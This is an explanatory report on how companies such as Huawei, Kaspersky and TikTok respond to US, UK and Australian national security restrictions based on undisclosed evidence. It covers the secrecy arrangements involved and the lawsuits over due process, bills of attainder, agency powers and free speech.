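# How firms respond to national security restrictions justified by undisclosed evidence

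## What are these restrictions, and what can a firm do about them?

A national security restriction limits what a company may sell, own or operate, on the grounds that the company or its product endangers the state. Over the past decade, governments have restricted telecoms suppliers, an antivirus maker and a social media app. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to take two of its models offline. Officials often withhold part of their case for such a restriction. Undisclosed evidence is evidence that a government relies on but does not show the restricted company, whether or not it is formally classified.

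The firm then has to answer an accusation that it can read only in part. When Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, sued the US government in March 2019, one of its chairmen, Guo Ping, complained that Congress had "repeatedly failed to produce any evidence to support its restrictions on Huawei products" (Pressman, *Why Chinese Telecom Giant Huawei Is Suing the U.S. Government*, 2019). A firm in that position mostly cannot rebut the accusation directly, so it turns to other means, from lawsuits to leaving the country.

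### The three main cases

Huawei faced three such measures within two years. In August 2018 President Trump signed a defence act whose section 889 restricts federal purchasing of equipment from certain makers, including Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE (Election Assistance Commission, *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?*, 2022). Agencies have been unable to buy systems that depend on this equipment since August 2019, or to hire contractors that use it themselves since August 2020 (procurement officials' *Section 889 Policies*). On 23 August 2018 Australian ministers told mobile carriers that using certain foreign-influenced vendors in 5G networks might breach a new legal duty to protect those networks (Australian government, *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, 2018). On 14 July 2020 British ministers announced that operators had to stop buying Huawei 5G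 equipment after that December and remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The British decision became legally binding only in October 2022, when 35 operators received a formal direction (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

Kaspersky is a Russian cybersecurity company, best known for antivirus software. On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal agencies. The text, which the US cybersecurity agency now publishes as *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to begin at day 90. A much broader measure followed on 20 June 2024, when the Commerce Department used an executive order on technology supply chains to forbid Kaspersky to provide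 antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) gives 29 September as the cut-off for updates to existing software. Customers who kept the software faced no penalty.

The Chinese company ByteDance owned the video app TikTok when President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. Congress passed the act as part of an emergency spending law, as Thompson Hine's *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok* (2024) explains. The act set a 270-day deadline, which the president could extend by certifying progress towards a sale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The summary that opens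 the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) states that, from 19 January 2025, companies in the United States could not lawfully provide services to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its US operation was free of Chinese control. The justices upheld the act two days before that date.

Most of these measures bind someone other than the firm they hurt. Section 889 binds agencies and contractors, the Australian guidance and the British direction bind network operators, and the TikTok law works mainly through the companies that carry the app, such as app stores and hosting providers. Only the Kaspersky sales ban directly restricts what the targeted firm itself can do. Huawei could not have carried out the British direction itself, because the equipment was in other companies' networks.

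### Why governments withhold evidence

Governments usually withhold evidence to protect their sources. A report that an engineer passed customer data to a security service may come from one of the few people who knew, and publishing it could identify that person. Governments also need to protect their methods. If they publish an intercepted message, its senders will learn which of their channels somebody else can read and stop using it. Some evidence comes from allied governments, which commonly share intelligence on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without their consent, so a government may hold a convincing report that it isn't free to show.

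Hazardous technical detail, such as a precise account of an unrepaired software flaw or of a way to extract dangerous instructions from an AI model, is useful to anyone who reads it. But the firm that made the product is also best placed to repair it, so withholding the detail from that firm can hinder repairs in a way that withholding an informant's name does not.

Secrecy can also hide a weak case, and a firm that cannot see the evidence has no reliable way to tell whether the case against it is weak.

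Gaps in the public record do not always mean undisclosed evidence. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's sales, it withheld from the public an appendix that replied to the company's arguments point by point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) attributes this to confidential business information in the appendix.

### How much the firm gets to see

At one extreme, a government gives no reasons. British law allows this. The *Designation notices* section of the Communications Act, which Parliament added in 2021, requires a minister who designates a supplier as a security risk to give reasons, except to the extent that the minister considers that doing so would harm national security. In Huawei's case, however, the government published its grounds and described them as complete.

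A government may instead give reasons without evidence. The Australian ministers explained why 5G blurs the line between the sensitive core of a network and its edge, and said that their review had found "no combination of technical security controls" that dealt with the risk. They did not publish the review or name any vendor. The public learned which vendors were affected when Huawei's Australian arm wrote on Twitter that the government had told it that Huawei and ZTE could not supply 5G technology. AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018) reproduced the message.

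One document can mix the two kinds of ground. The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, which a minister signed on 12 October 2022, gives the government's assessment that the Chinese state has carried out cyber-attacks on Britain, without supporting evidence. A few lines later, it criticises Huawei's engineering and quotes the annual reports of the board that oversaw the inspection of the company's equipment. Huawei could dispute the engineering criticism on its merits, but it could do little about the cyber-attack claim except deny any part in the attacks.

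An unclassified summary gives the firm a version of the secret evidence with the sensitive details removed. The firm might learn that a foreign agency had approached its staff for customer data, but not which staff or when. The summary is more useful if it keeps enough detail for the firm to contradict the evidence. Under another arrangement, only lawyers with a security clearance may read the evidence and argue about it, and they may not tell their client what it is. They can challenge a report's logic but cannot check its facts with the employee who would know if they were wrong.

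The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* publicly set out a congressional committee's concerns about TikTok, including mass collection of Americans' data, espionage and propaganda. In court, the government added classified evidence that neither TikTok nor its lawyers could see. The Supreme Court said it had decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased, because secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns"; The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) quotes both passages. He also wanted Congress or the committee that drafts federal court rules to address the problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence*.

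These arrangements can't be ranked simply by how much they disclose. A long public record helps a firm little if the decisive fact is only in the supplement, and a short summary may be enough if it includes that fact.

Timing also matters, because pre-deprivation notice lets a firm learn the grounds for a restriction and answer them before the restriction takes effect. Kaspersky received Commerce's provisional findings on 5 October 2023, more than eight months before the ban. British ministers must consult a vendor before designating it, so far as is reasonably practicable, according to the consultation on Huawei under the UK government's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*. In 2017, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security had already issued its directive, and the 90 days were running, when its notice *Removal of Kaspersky-Branded Products* (2017) offered Kaspersky and other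 affected companies a chance to respond.

### What a firm can do

A firm can comply with the government's demands, which may include selling the business. It can sue, asking a court to suspend the measure or strike it down. It can offer safeguards, such as inspections or local data storage, in the hope of avoiding the full restriction. It can lobby officials and legislators and try to sway public opinion. It can also leave the market, or replace what the restriction has cut off, such as customers or components.

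Two older schemes from social science help to sort these responses. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes what customers and members of organisations do when they notice things getting worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change things (voice), and loyalty makes them slower to leave. Political scientists later applied the scheme to citizens and governments. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver listed five ways in which organisations respond to outside pressure, from passive to actively resistant: acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy and manipulate. The six responses fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

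| Response | Hirschman | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Loyalty, loosely | Acquiesce |
| Offer safeguards | Voice | Compromise |
| Leave | Exit | Avoid |
| Build substitutes | Partial exit | Avoid |
| Sue | Voice | Defy |
| Lobby | Voice | Manipulate |

Oliver's list is more useful for telling responses apart because it separates three that Hirschman would call voice. A firm can offer safeguards to address the government's concern, sue to contest the measure itself, or lobby. Oliver's term for the third is "manipulate", which sounds harsh for ordinary lobbying but means trying to change the source of the pressure.

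Hirschman argues that a complaint carries more weight when the person complaining could credibly leave. A firm loses this leverage when the government wants it gone. Kaspersky, for example, could hardly have put pressure on the Commerce Department by threatening to leave the United States. TikTok was in a stronger position because many Americans used the app and some of them brought their own case against the law alongside the company's.

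In practice firms combine these responses, often within a single document. Two days after the 2017 directive, Kaspersky (2017) denied improper ties to any government and in the same sentence thanked the department for the chance to supply more information. During the Commerce investigation, Kaspersky asked for meetings after receiving a subpoena in May 2022, and got two. In January 2024 it submitted a written reply that disputed the factual basis of the proposed ban and also offered measures to reduce the risk, in case that argument failed. Commerce rejected both. The company then announced that it would begin closing its US operations on 20 July 2024 because the business was no longer viable (International Trade Insights, 2024).

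Pressman pointed out that Huawei's lawsuit might take years in court but could still help the company argue against similar bans in other countries, where US officials were lobbying for them. Weeks earlier, Huawei's executives had rebutted the American charges on stage at a trade fair in Barcelona.

Responses can also undermine each other, since adapting to one government's restriction may give another government a reason to impose its own. After US sanctions cut Huawei off from American chip technology, it built substitutes by moving much of its supply chain to China and relying more on Chinese components. The British government then listed this change among its reasons for designating Huawei, because it regarded the new parts as "unknown and untested".

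### Limits of the sample

Three firms are a thin basis for prediction, and all three had an owner or headquarters in a country that the restricting government distrusted, which was central to the objection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service. Better engineering cannot remove that legal obligation. An American AI developer facing its own government does not start with this problem, so the failure of Kaspersky's offers is weaker evidence about such a developer's chances than it might seem.

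The measures also restrict sales, purchases or access to a market. Nobody ordered Kaspersky or Huawei to stop developing a product, so Kaspersky could go on writing software in Moscow and Huawei could go on making 5G equipment for other countries. No known case, including those of 2026, is a government order to stop training an AI model.

The cases are also not independent of one another. In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of its 5G networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35 per cent, and its cybersecurity experts were satisfied that they could manage the risk. They changed their advice in July because of the new American sanctions. The British order to remove Huawei was partly a result of the US decision, so it is not fully separate evidence of how governments behave.

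Unannounced settlements are the hardest gap to fill. When a supplier drops a product after a private warning, or accepts safeguards before officials publish anything, there is no public judgment or notice to consult. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the Kaspersky ban "the first of its kind", and issued it almost three years after the Justice Department referred the case. Outsiders cannot tell how many other inquiries ended earlier, or on what terms. Talks broke down in a disproportionate share of the visible cases, which probably makes concessions look less effective than they are.

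## How much of the evidence was really secret?

The three main cases differed considerably in how much evidence the government kept secret. American accusations against Huawei depended heavily on evidence the company could not see. Officials also had classified evidence against Kaspersky and TikTok, but they published a long case against each company and argued that the published evidence was enough.

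### Huawei

In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published a report on Huawei and ZTE, after an eleven-month investigation by its staff. According to the Washington Times (2012), the main accusations were that the two companies' equipment secretly sent data back to China and had flaws that let hackers into computer and phone networks, and that the companies had broken US law, including the rules on sanctions and bribery. The committee also advised private companies not to do business with either firm because of the risk of corporate espionage.

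The published text gave few details. According to WGBH's *Do Chinese Tech Firms Pose U.S. Security Threat* (2012), the committee said much of the evidence was classified. It put that material in a separate annex that was closed to Huawei, ZTE and the businesses it wanted to stop buying from them. A small telephone company deciding whether to replace its Huawei equipment mostly had to trust the committee.

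Both firms denied helping Beijing to spy, and they could probably have done little more. An engineer can check whether equipment sends data to China only after learning which model, software version and customer's network the accusation concerns.

Nicholas Lardy, a China specialist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told WGBH that the report was full of unsubstantiated assertions. He doubted that Huawei had significant ties to the Chinese government, because state-owned companies in China rotate their top managers every three or four years and Huawei had not. His inference is sensible and rests on public facts about who ran the company, but it doesn't bear on whether the equipment leaked data or whether Beijing could give orders to a private company.

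The British evidence was much more open, since the inspection board's criticisms of Huawei's software engineering were public. But poor engineering is a different accusation from spying. A badly written program may let in any competent attacker, but it is not evidence that the manufacturer meant to let anyone in.

American officials also made claims about Huawei privately to allied governments, so British ministers could have known things that Huawei and the British public did not. It is unclear how much those claims mattered. Any such claims made by January 2020 had not persuaded ministers to exclude Huawei altogether, and when ministers decided to do so that July, the sanctions they gave as their reason were public.

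### Kaspersky

Kaspersky's lawsuits produced the clearest account of what the government held. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, considered classified intelligence reports as well as public material before she issued the 2017 directive. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) explains that officials placed the classified material in an annex to the administrative record, the file of material an agency relied on, which a US court reviews if someone challenges the decision. But in her decision memo, Duke described her determination as "based on the unclassified record alone".

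The unclassified record contained hundreds of pages of source documents and more than a hundred pages of analysis, and supported a three-part argument. Antivirus software has to read every file on a computer, and it regularly downloads updates from its maker. Someone who controlled that channel could copy a document under the pretext of a virus check, send malicious code disguised as an update, or withhold an update the computer needed.

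Officials then pointed to the people who ran the company. Eugene Kaspersky, its founder, had studied at an engineering school overseen by the KGB, the Soviet security service, and had worked for the Ministry of Defence. The chief operating officer was a former lieutenant-colonel, and the top lawyer had worked for the KGB. Finally, the department argued that Russian law requires private firms to assist the Federal Security Service, the KGB's main domestic successor, and to install equipment that lets the service monitor data passing between a company and its users.

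Most of this could be established without secret evidence, since customers can read the software's licence agreement and Russia's statutes are public. In Kaspersky Lab's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), the company's lawyers described the record as consisting "almost entirely of unsubstantiated news reports" and allegations. They objected that the only two technical assessments came from a centre inside the department. They also argued that the record gave no reason for acting urgently in 2017, because the government was citing a 2012 magazine article that made many of the same arguments. They said the change since then was the political pressure that followed Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

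Kaspersky also objected that the government's lawyers kept mentioning evidence they claimed not to need. In its memorandum, the department asserted that the classified material "does, of course, further support" Duke's decision, and reserved the right to raise it if the judge found the public record insufficient. Kaspersky replied that if officials had not relied on the classified evidence, they should delete every reference to it.

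This was a fair objection. A judge who knows that more evidence exists may be more willing to believe the visible part, and the firm cannot correct that impression. The reservation also meant that Kaspersky could not win just by refuting the public record, because that would have opened an argument over material it could not read. The judge dismissed the company's suits without needing the classified annex, so that argument never took place.

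Some of the unclassified evidence reached Kaspersky late. Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the department in July 2017 to offer information, and in August the department replied that it would be in touch shortly. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the company heard nothing more until the directive was issued. Its lawyers say they received the supporting file on 29 September, about two weeks after the directive, and only because they asked for it.

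The department included an expert opinion on Russian law with its final decision in December, after Kaspersky had made its written submission in November. The September file had already discussed Russian law, so the company could answer the general point before the decision, but it could not answer the expert. The department's lawyers argued that it had no constitutional right to do so. None of this material was classified, but evidence that arrived with the decision was no more use to Kaspersky in changing the department's mind than evidence in the annex. The company could at least dispute it afterwards, in court and in front of customers.

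### TikTok

The public evidence about TikTok concerned the data the app collects and China's power to demand it. Some of this evidence came from negotiations in 2021 and 2022, when ByteDance tried to agree on security safeguards with US officials. A draft agreement listed the kinds of data involved, including users' typing rhythms and the contacts stored on their devices, and the Supreme Court cited it as evidence of how much TikTok collected.

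The Federal Bureau of Investigation added that when users let TikTok read their contact lists, the app can take any data in them. That may include the names, photographs and job titles of people who have never used TikTok. Other public filings described China's long effort to gather data on Americans, and how hard it was to check what passed between TikTok and its parent company.

The government withheld two other sets of material. Before Congress voted, its members received classified briefings that TikTok and the public could not attend. The government later gave the judges its classified evidence and released the related filings with passages blacked out.

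The Supreme Court set the classified evidence aside when it upheld the law, although people sometimes claim that the courts relied partly on it. The government had given two reasons for the law: China might collect Americans' data, and it might covertly manipulate what they saw. The appeals court had accepted both. The Supreme Court relied only on data collection, which was easier to support in public, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Covert manipulation would have been much harder to document, because the government's own worry was that nobody could detect it.

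Justice Gorsuch based his objection to secret evidence on *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 case about an engineer who had lost his security clearance. The Court said in that case that the government must normally disclose its evidence so that the person accused can "show that it is untrue". Gorsuch noted that the government had withheld the TikTok evidence from the lawyers as well as their clients, so not even a lawyer with a security clearance could check it for contradictions on the company's behalf. He thought there might be a way to handle classified evidence that gave a firm a comparable chance to respond, but he did not propose one.

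Although he objected to secret evidence more openly than any other justice, he voted to uphold the law and did not think the government needed such evidence. He thought the record gave "compelling reason for concern", though he called his observations tentative and complained that the court had had only two weeks to decide the case.

### Proven harm and possible compulsion

Companies and governments in these disputes often argued about different claims. A government may claim that a firm has already done harm, for example by passing a customer's files to a foreign intelligence service. Or it may claim that a foreign state could force the firm to do such harm, or could use the firm's products to do it without the firm's help.

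The companies mostly answered the accusation of past harm. In a July 2017 letter, Eugene Kaspersky assured the department that his company had never helped any government with cyber-espionage and never would. When Kaspersky Lab later appealed against the act of Congress banning its products from federal systems, it argued that Congress was punishing it for past action.

Officials and judges mostly described a future risk. Tatel (2018), who wrote the appeals court's opinion, summarised the concern behind the directive as the risk that Russia "could exploit Kaspersky's access to federal computers for ill". The court rejected the company's claim that it was being punished and pointed to the security of federal information systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's U.S. Government Ban Upheld by Appeals Court*. In TikTok's case, the Supreme Court was willing to assume that China had not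 yet used ByteDance to get at Americans' data, but it thought the government could reasonably infer that China might.

The two claims need very different evidence. To prove past harm, a government has to show who took which file, when, and how, and it often knows this from a source it wants to protect. To show that a foreign state could compel a firm, the government needs evidence that the firm has valuable access, that the state has power over the firm, and that the state would want to use that power. Evidence of access can come from the product's own documentation, and evidence of power from published laws. As evidence of what Russia and China would want to do, American officials relied largely on public assessments of how the two states had behaved elsewhere.

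Public evidence is much weaker on how likely China is to compel ByteDance to hand over data. TikTok focused on this weakness. It largely accepted the government's account of how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had easier ways to get the same information. Secret evidence might have helped the government here. An intercepted order to ByteDance, for instance, would have made TikTok's argument very hard to sustain. The justices did not look for such evidence. They deferred to the government, accepting its forecast as reasonable without deciding whether it was right, so the government did not have to prove the most uncertain part of its case.

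A company's clean record does little to rebut the claim that a government could compel it to cooperate. It may never have handed over customers' data only because no one has yet ordered it to. Someone else may also exploit its products without its knowledge. The district court said the risk from Kaspersky's products existed with or without the company's "consent, cooperation, or knowledge", and even an honest company cannot rule out access it does not know about. A foreign intelligence service might also leave valuable access unused for years, since using it risks discovery, and outsiders could not tell this apart from a lack of interest.

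Kaspersky had been in business since 1997 and claimed more than 400 million users. If two decades of access to users' computers had produced no public proof of misuse, that is at least weak evidence that misuse was rarer, or less attractive to Russia, than the government feared. The evidence is weak because anyone misusing that access would have tried to hide it.

The compulsion argument is also flawed because it applies to too many companies. Any firm based in Russia or China is subject to that country's laws, however it has behaved. Kaspersky objected on appeal that Congress had banished one company over "general concerns that affect others", and TikTok argued that other apps could collect just as much data. The Supreme Court replied that the government need not deal with a whole problem at once, and that TikTok's scale justified treating it differently. The government could have made a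 similar argument about Kaspersky, because antivirus software has unusual access to a computer.

These are adequate reasons for starting with TikTok or Kaspersky. They don't rule out that officials picked these firms partly because of something in the classified evidence, or because the firms were famous and politically easy to act against.

### Whether secret evidence decided the votes

The strongest argument that secrecy mattered is that officials could tell members of Congress things about TikTok in closed briefings that the company had no chance to correct. If those briefings won votes, secret evidence helped produce the law that judges reviewed on the public record alone. The Supreme Court also gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do, and some members may have formed those predictions in the briefings. The classified evidence could therefore have influenced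 the result even though the justices never considered it.

Something similar may have happened with Kaspersky. In May 2017 six heads of US intelligence agencies, including the directors of the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, told a Senate committee at a public hearing that they would not be comfortable using Kaspersky products. Senators knew that these officials saw secret intelligence, so they could reasonably suspect that the answer was based on more than press reports. Congress banned the products throughout the federal government before the end of the year.

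The counterargument is that the public case was enough to persuade a legislator who had never attended a briefing. President Trump's executive order of August 2020 had warned that TikTok's data could help China track federal employees, compile material for blackmail and spy on companies. The congressional committee's published report focused overwhelmingly on data collection, and the Supreme Court found no legislator who had disputed the risk. In March 2024 the House passed the measure by 352 votes to 65, and secret briefings would have had to change a great many minds to account for that margin. The Senate's vote of 79 to 18 in April is weaker evidence, because senators were voting on an entire emergency spending bill that included the TikTok provisions.

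Kaspersky's case also has a public explanation. Russia's interference in the 2016 election had made any Russian company with access to federal computers a political problem, and Kaspersky's own lawyers said this was the only significant change.

Even so, good public reasons for the law don't prove that those reasons persuaded Congress. The Supreme Court could test whether legislators would have acted without the worry about manipulation because it had a published record of what they and their committee had said. Outsiders can't test the influence of a classified briefing this way. The lack of dissent about the risk is also ambiguous, since the briefings may have kept members from raising doubts.

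Secret evidence most likely made legislators more willing to act, and perhaps quicker to do so, on a case that many of them would have accepted anyway. If so, disclosure would have helped some of the three firms more than others. Huawei might have gained a good deal from reading the 2012 annex, because the published accusations gave it so little detail to contest. TikTok might have changed some votes by answering the briefings before March 2024, but by the time its case reached the Supreme Court, rebutting all the classified evidence would not have changed the justices' reasoning.

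## Can a firm win in a US court without seeing the evidence?

Yes, and several firms have, because an American judge rarely has to decide whether a company endangers the country. When a firm sues a government agency, the judge asks whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that its own file supports. A firm can often argue all of these points from public documents.

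Many of these suits rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency needs only enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable person, and judges are even more lenient on national security. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the usual description of such review as "extremely deferential". But a judge may consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so if those turn out to be wrong, the government's lawyers can't substitute better ones in court.

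A suit against an act of Congress is harder. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover Congress, so the firm has to show that the law violates the Constitution.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law", and companies can invoke it. The leading case on how this applies to undisclosed evidence concerned wind farms.

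In 2012 Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites. Ralls sued that September, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. In July 2014 Ralls won in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court to require the government to share some of its evidence in such a review.

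In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, the DC Circuit held that the government must tell the firm what action it is taking, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. But the government could keep its classified evidence secret, according to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014). It might also be able to withhold unclassified documents under executive privilege, which protects the government's internal deliberations. Ralls still could not ask a court to decide whether its wind farms were a threat, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

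When the Ralls case went back to the lower court, the government handed over a large volume of unclassified material and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* calls this surprising and warns that other firms might not get the same treatment. Ralls had already completed its purchase, so the president's order took away property it owned. The two sides settled in late 2015 and did not publish the agreement.

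Most restricted firms lose customers and reputation rather than property. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that cars use to detect their surroundings, brought that kind of loss under the same rule. In January 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies", called the section 1260H list after the provision that requires it. Hesai sued in May 2024, lost in the district court in July 2025 and won on appeal in August 2026.

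Hesai's argument used a doctrine called stigma-plus, which began with a case about a police chief who posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a woman he named. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that she should have had notice and a hearing. It later explained that the insult alone would not have been enough, but she had also lost the legal right to buy alcohol, which everyone else had. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) applied this doctrine to Hesai. The Defense Department's list damages a company's reputation, and listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for certain government contracts. Hesai didn't have to name a contract it wanted.

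The Pentagon replied that advance notice would let companies hide their links to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. Judge Bradley Garcia answered that the Pentagon had to explain how this would happen in Hesai's case. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it was hard to see what notice would have helped it hide. The Pentagon also argued that the lack of notice had made no difference, because Hesai hadn't said what evidence it would have offered, but the court refused to assume this.

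The ruling lets an agency postpone notice in urgent cases if it can show a specific need. Garcia gave the example of a yacht that its owner could have sailed away or destroyed if warned that officials were coming to seize it. A government that believed a warning would defeat its order could use this exception, but it would have to explain its reasons to a judge.

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, lost the same constitutional claim four days before Hesai won it, in an opinion by the same judge. The results differed because of what the lawyers argued, not because of how much the government had kept secret. DJI argued only a version of stigma-plus that is harder to prove, which requires a firm to show that its bad name has more or less shut it out of its trade. This was a poor choice because DJI dominates the world market in consumer drones. DJI also mentioned that it could no longer contract with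 the Pentagon but built no argument on it, so Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, treated the point as abandoned.

The court did not restore either Ralls or Hesai to its earlier position. The D.C. Circuit told the Pentagon to give Hesai the process it was due but left the disputed listing in force, as it had in earlier cases about terrorist designations. By then Hesai was also on a newer list, published in June 2026.

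### Punishment by Congress

The Constitution bans bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature punishes a named person or group without a trial. This seems like an ideal argument for a company that Congress has named in a statute after closed briefings, because the ban forbids legislators from acting as a court, however good their evidence is.

A firm making this argument has to show that the law is a punishment, which is difficult. Judges ask whether the law resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, whether its burdens make sense for some purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators showed that they meant to punish. Kaspersky failed these tests in November 2018, a little under a year after it first went to court. Judge David Tatel thought that removing the software from federal networks was a reasonable precaution and compared it to "a customer's decision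 to take its business elsewhere", as quoted by Courthouse News. He accepted that Congress could, in another case, brand a company as disloyal so severely that the law would count as punishment.

Kaspersky's separate suit against the 2017 directive failed because Congress had since passed a broader ban, which would have kept the company's products off federal computers even if Kaspersky had won. The trial judge therefore held that Kaspersky lacked standing, the requirement that a court be able to remedy the harm a plaintiff complains of (Venable, 2018). As a result, no judge had to rule on Kaspersky's serious complaint about how the department had handled its evidence.

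Huawei made the attainder argument against section 889, the ban on federal purchases of its equipment. It sued in Texas in March 2019 and lost in February 2020. Judge Amos Mazzant relied heavily on the Kaspersky ruling. He reasoned that Huawei could still sell to private customers in the United States and that nobody has a constitutional right to federal contracts. He also rejected its due process claim. TikTok made the attainder argument against the 2024 act, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it as well.

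Congress can nearly always describe a restriction on a foreign supplier as a precaution. The argument might work better for a company that was plainly restricted in retaliation for something it had said or done.

### Agency powers

A firm can also argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it used. Huawei made this argument against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, which in November 2019 stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat. Huawei told the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a telecoms regulator had no authority to make national security judgments. The court disagreed in June 2021. It said Congress had told the FCC to manage the subsidies in the public interest, and that judging risks to phone networks was well within the agency's competence. The court declined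 to review the FCC's decision to name Huawei as a threat, because that decision was still provisional when Huawei filed its case.

China Telecom (Americas), the US arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, lost its licence to carry calls in the United States in October 2021. It wanted a live hearing with witnesses. In December 2022, thirteen months after the company sued, the D.C. Circuit held that an exchange of written arguments had been enough and that the unclassified evidence justified the FCC's decision. In both cases, the FCC had given the firms a chance to respond and published long explanations, which left a judge little to fault.

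TikTok had much more success in 2020, when the government was in a hurry. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign transactions in an emergency, and the Commerce Department moved to remove TikTok from American app stores. The act does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and photographs. TikTok sued on 18 September. Nine days later Judge Carl Nichols suspended the download ban, finding that the department had probably exceeded these limits. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked further restrictions in October at the request of three people who made their living on the app, and Nichols also blocked them in December. President Biden withdrew Trump's orders in June 2021.

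TikTok won without having to disprove the security case. But a win of this kind lasts only until Congress changes the law, and the 2024 act contained no such exception.

### Free speech

Nichols based his 2020 TikTok injunctions on the limits of the emergency powers act, although people often remember that year's TikTok injunctions as free speech victories. The speech ruling that year concerned WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A group of American users sued in August, and in September a California judge suspended the government's ban. Many Chinese Americans had no real alternative for talking to relatives in China, and she thought a complete ban probably restricted much more speech than necessary. She also found that officials had plenty of general evidence about China but only modest evidence about WeChat itself.

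TikTok brought its own free speech case in May 2024, against the act that required its sale. Its chances depended largely on which standard judges used to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the act in December 2024. Six weeks later, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that protecting Americans' data is unrelated to what people say on the app.

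The WeChat users had won under roughly the same intermediate test, but the government's position was stronger in 2024 for two reasons. Congress had held hearings and published findings about TikTok in particular, whereas the WeChat order rested mostly on concerns about China. The act also let TikTok continue under a new owner, so the justices did not have to treat it as a simple ban. TikTok proposed milder measures, but intermediate scrutiny didn't require the government to choose the mildest one that would work.

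### Thin records

Firms have done best when they could show that the agency's own file did not support its decision. The Pentagon put Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, on an earlier version of its military list in January 2021. Its reasons included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence, which much of the electronics industry was also making. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing in March, six weeks after Xiaomi sued. In May he did the same for Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, about two months after its suit. The Pentagon agreed to drop Xiaomi that month, and neither company was on the replacement list that President Biden issued in June.

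Congress had meanwhile written a new law, Section 1260H, which covers more kinds of company than the old one. Since December 2024 it has also reached firms merely "affiliated with" the Chinese army or certain ministries, which can mean no more than a close informal association. In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listings of Hesai in July and DJI in September, though he rejected part of the Pentagon's case each time. In Hesai's case he found that the department's reading of the statute would make part of it meaningless, as Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports. In DJI's, he found too little evidence that the Communist Party owned the company, according to DroneXL's *DJI Loses Pentagon Lawsuit* (2025). But the Pentagon had given several grounds and needed only one to hold up.

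WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms, defeated every ground the Pentagon gave for listing it. The Pentagon listed the company on 8 June 2026, explaining in one sentence that it was indirectly owned by the body that supervises China's state companies and indirectly affiliated with China's defence science agency and army. WuXi sued three days later, and only after that saw excerpts from the 23-page internal report behind the explanation.

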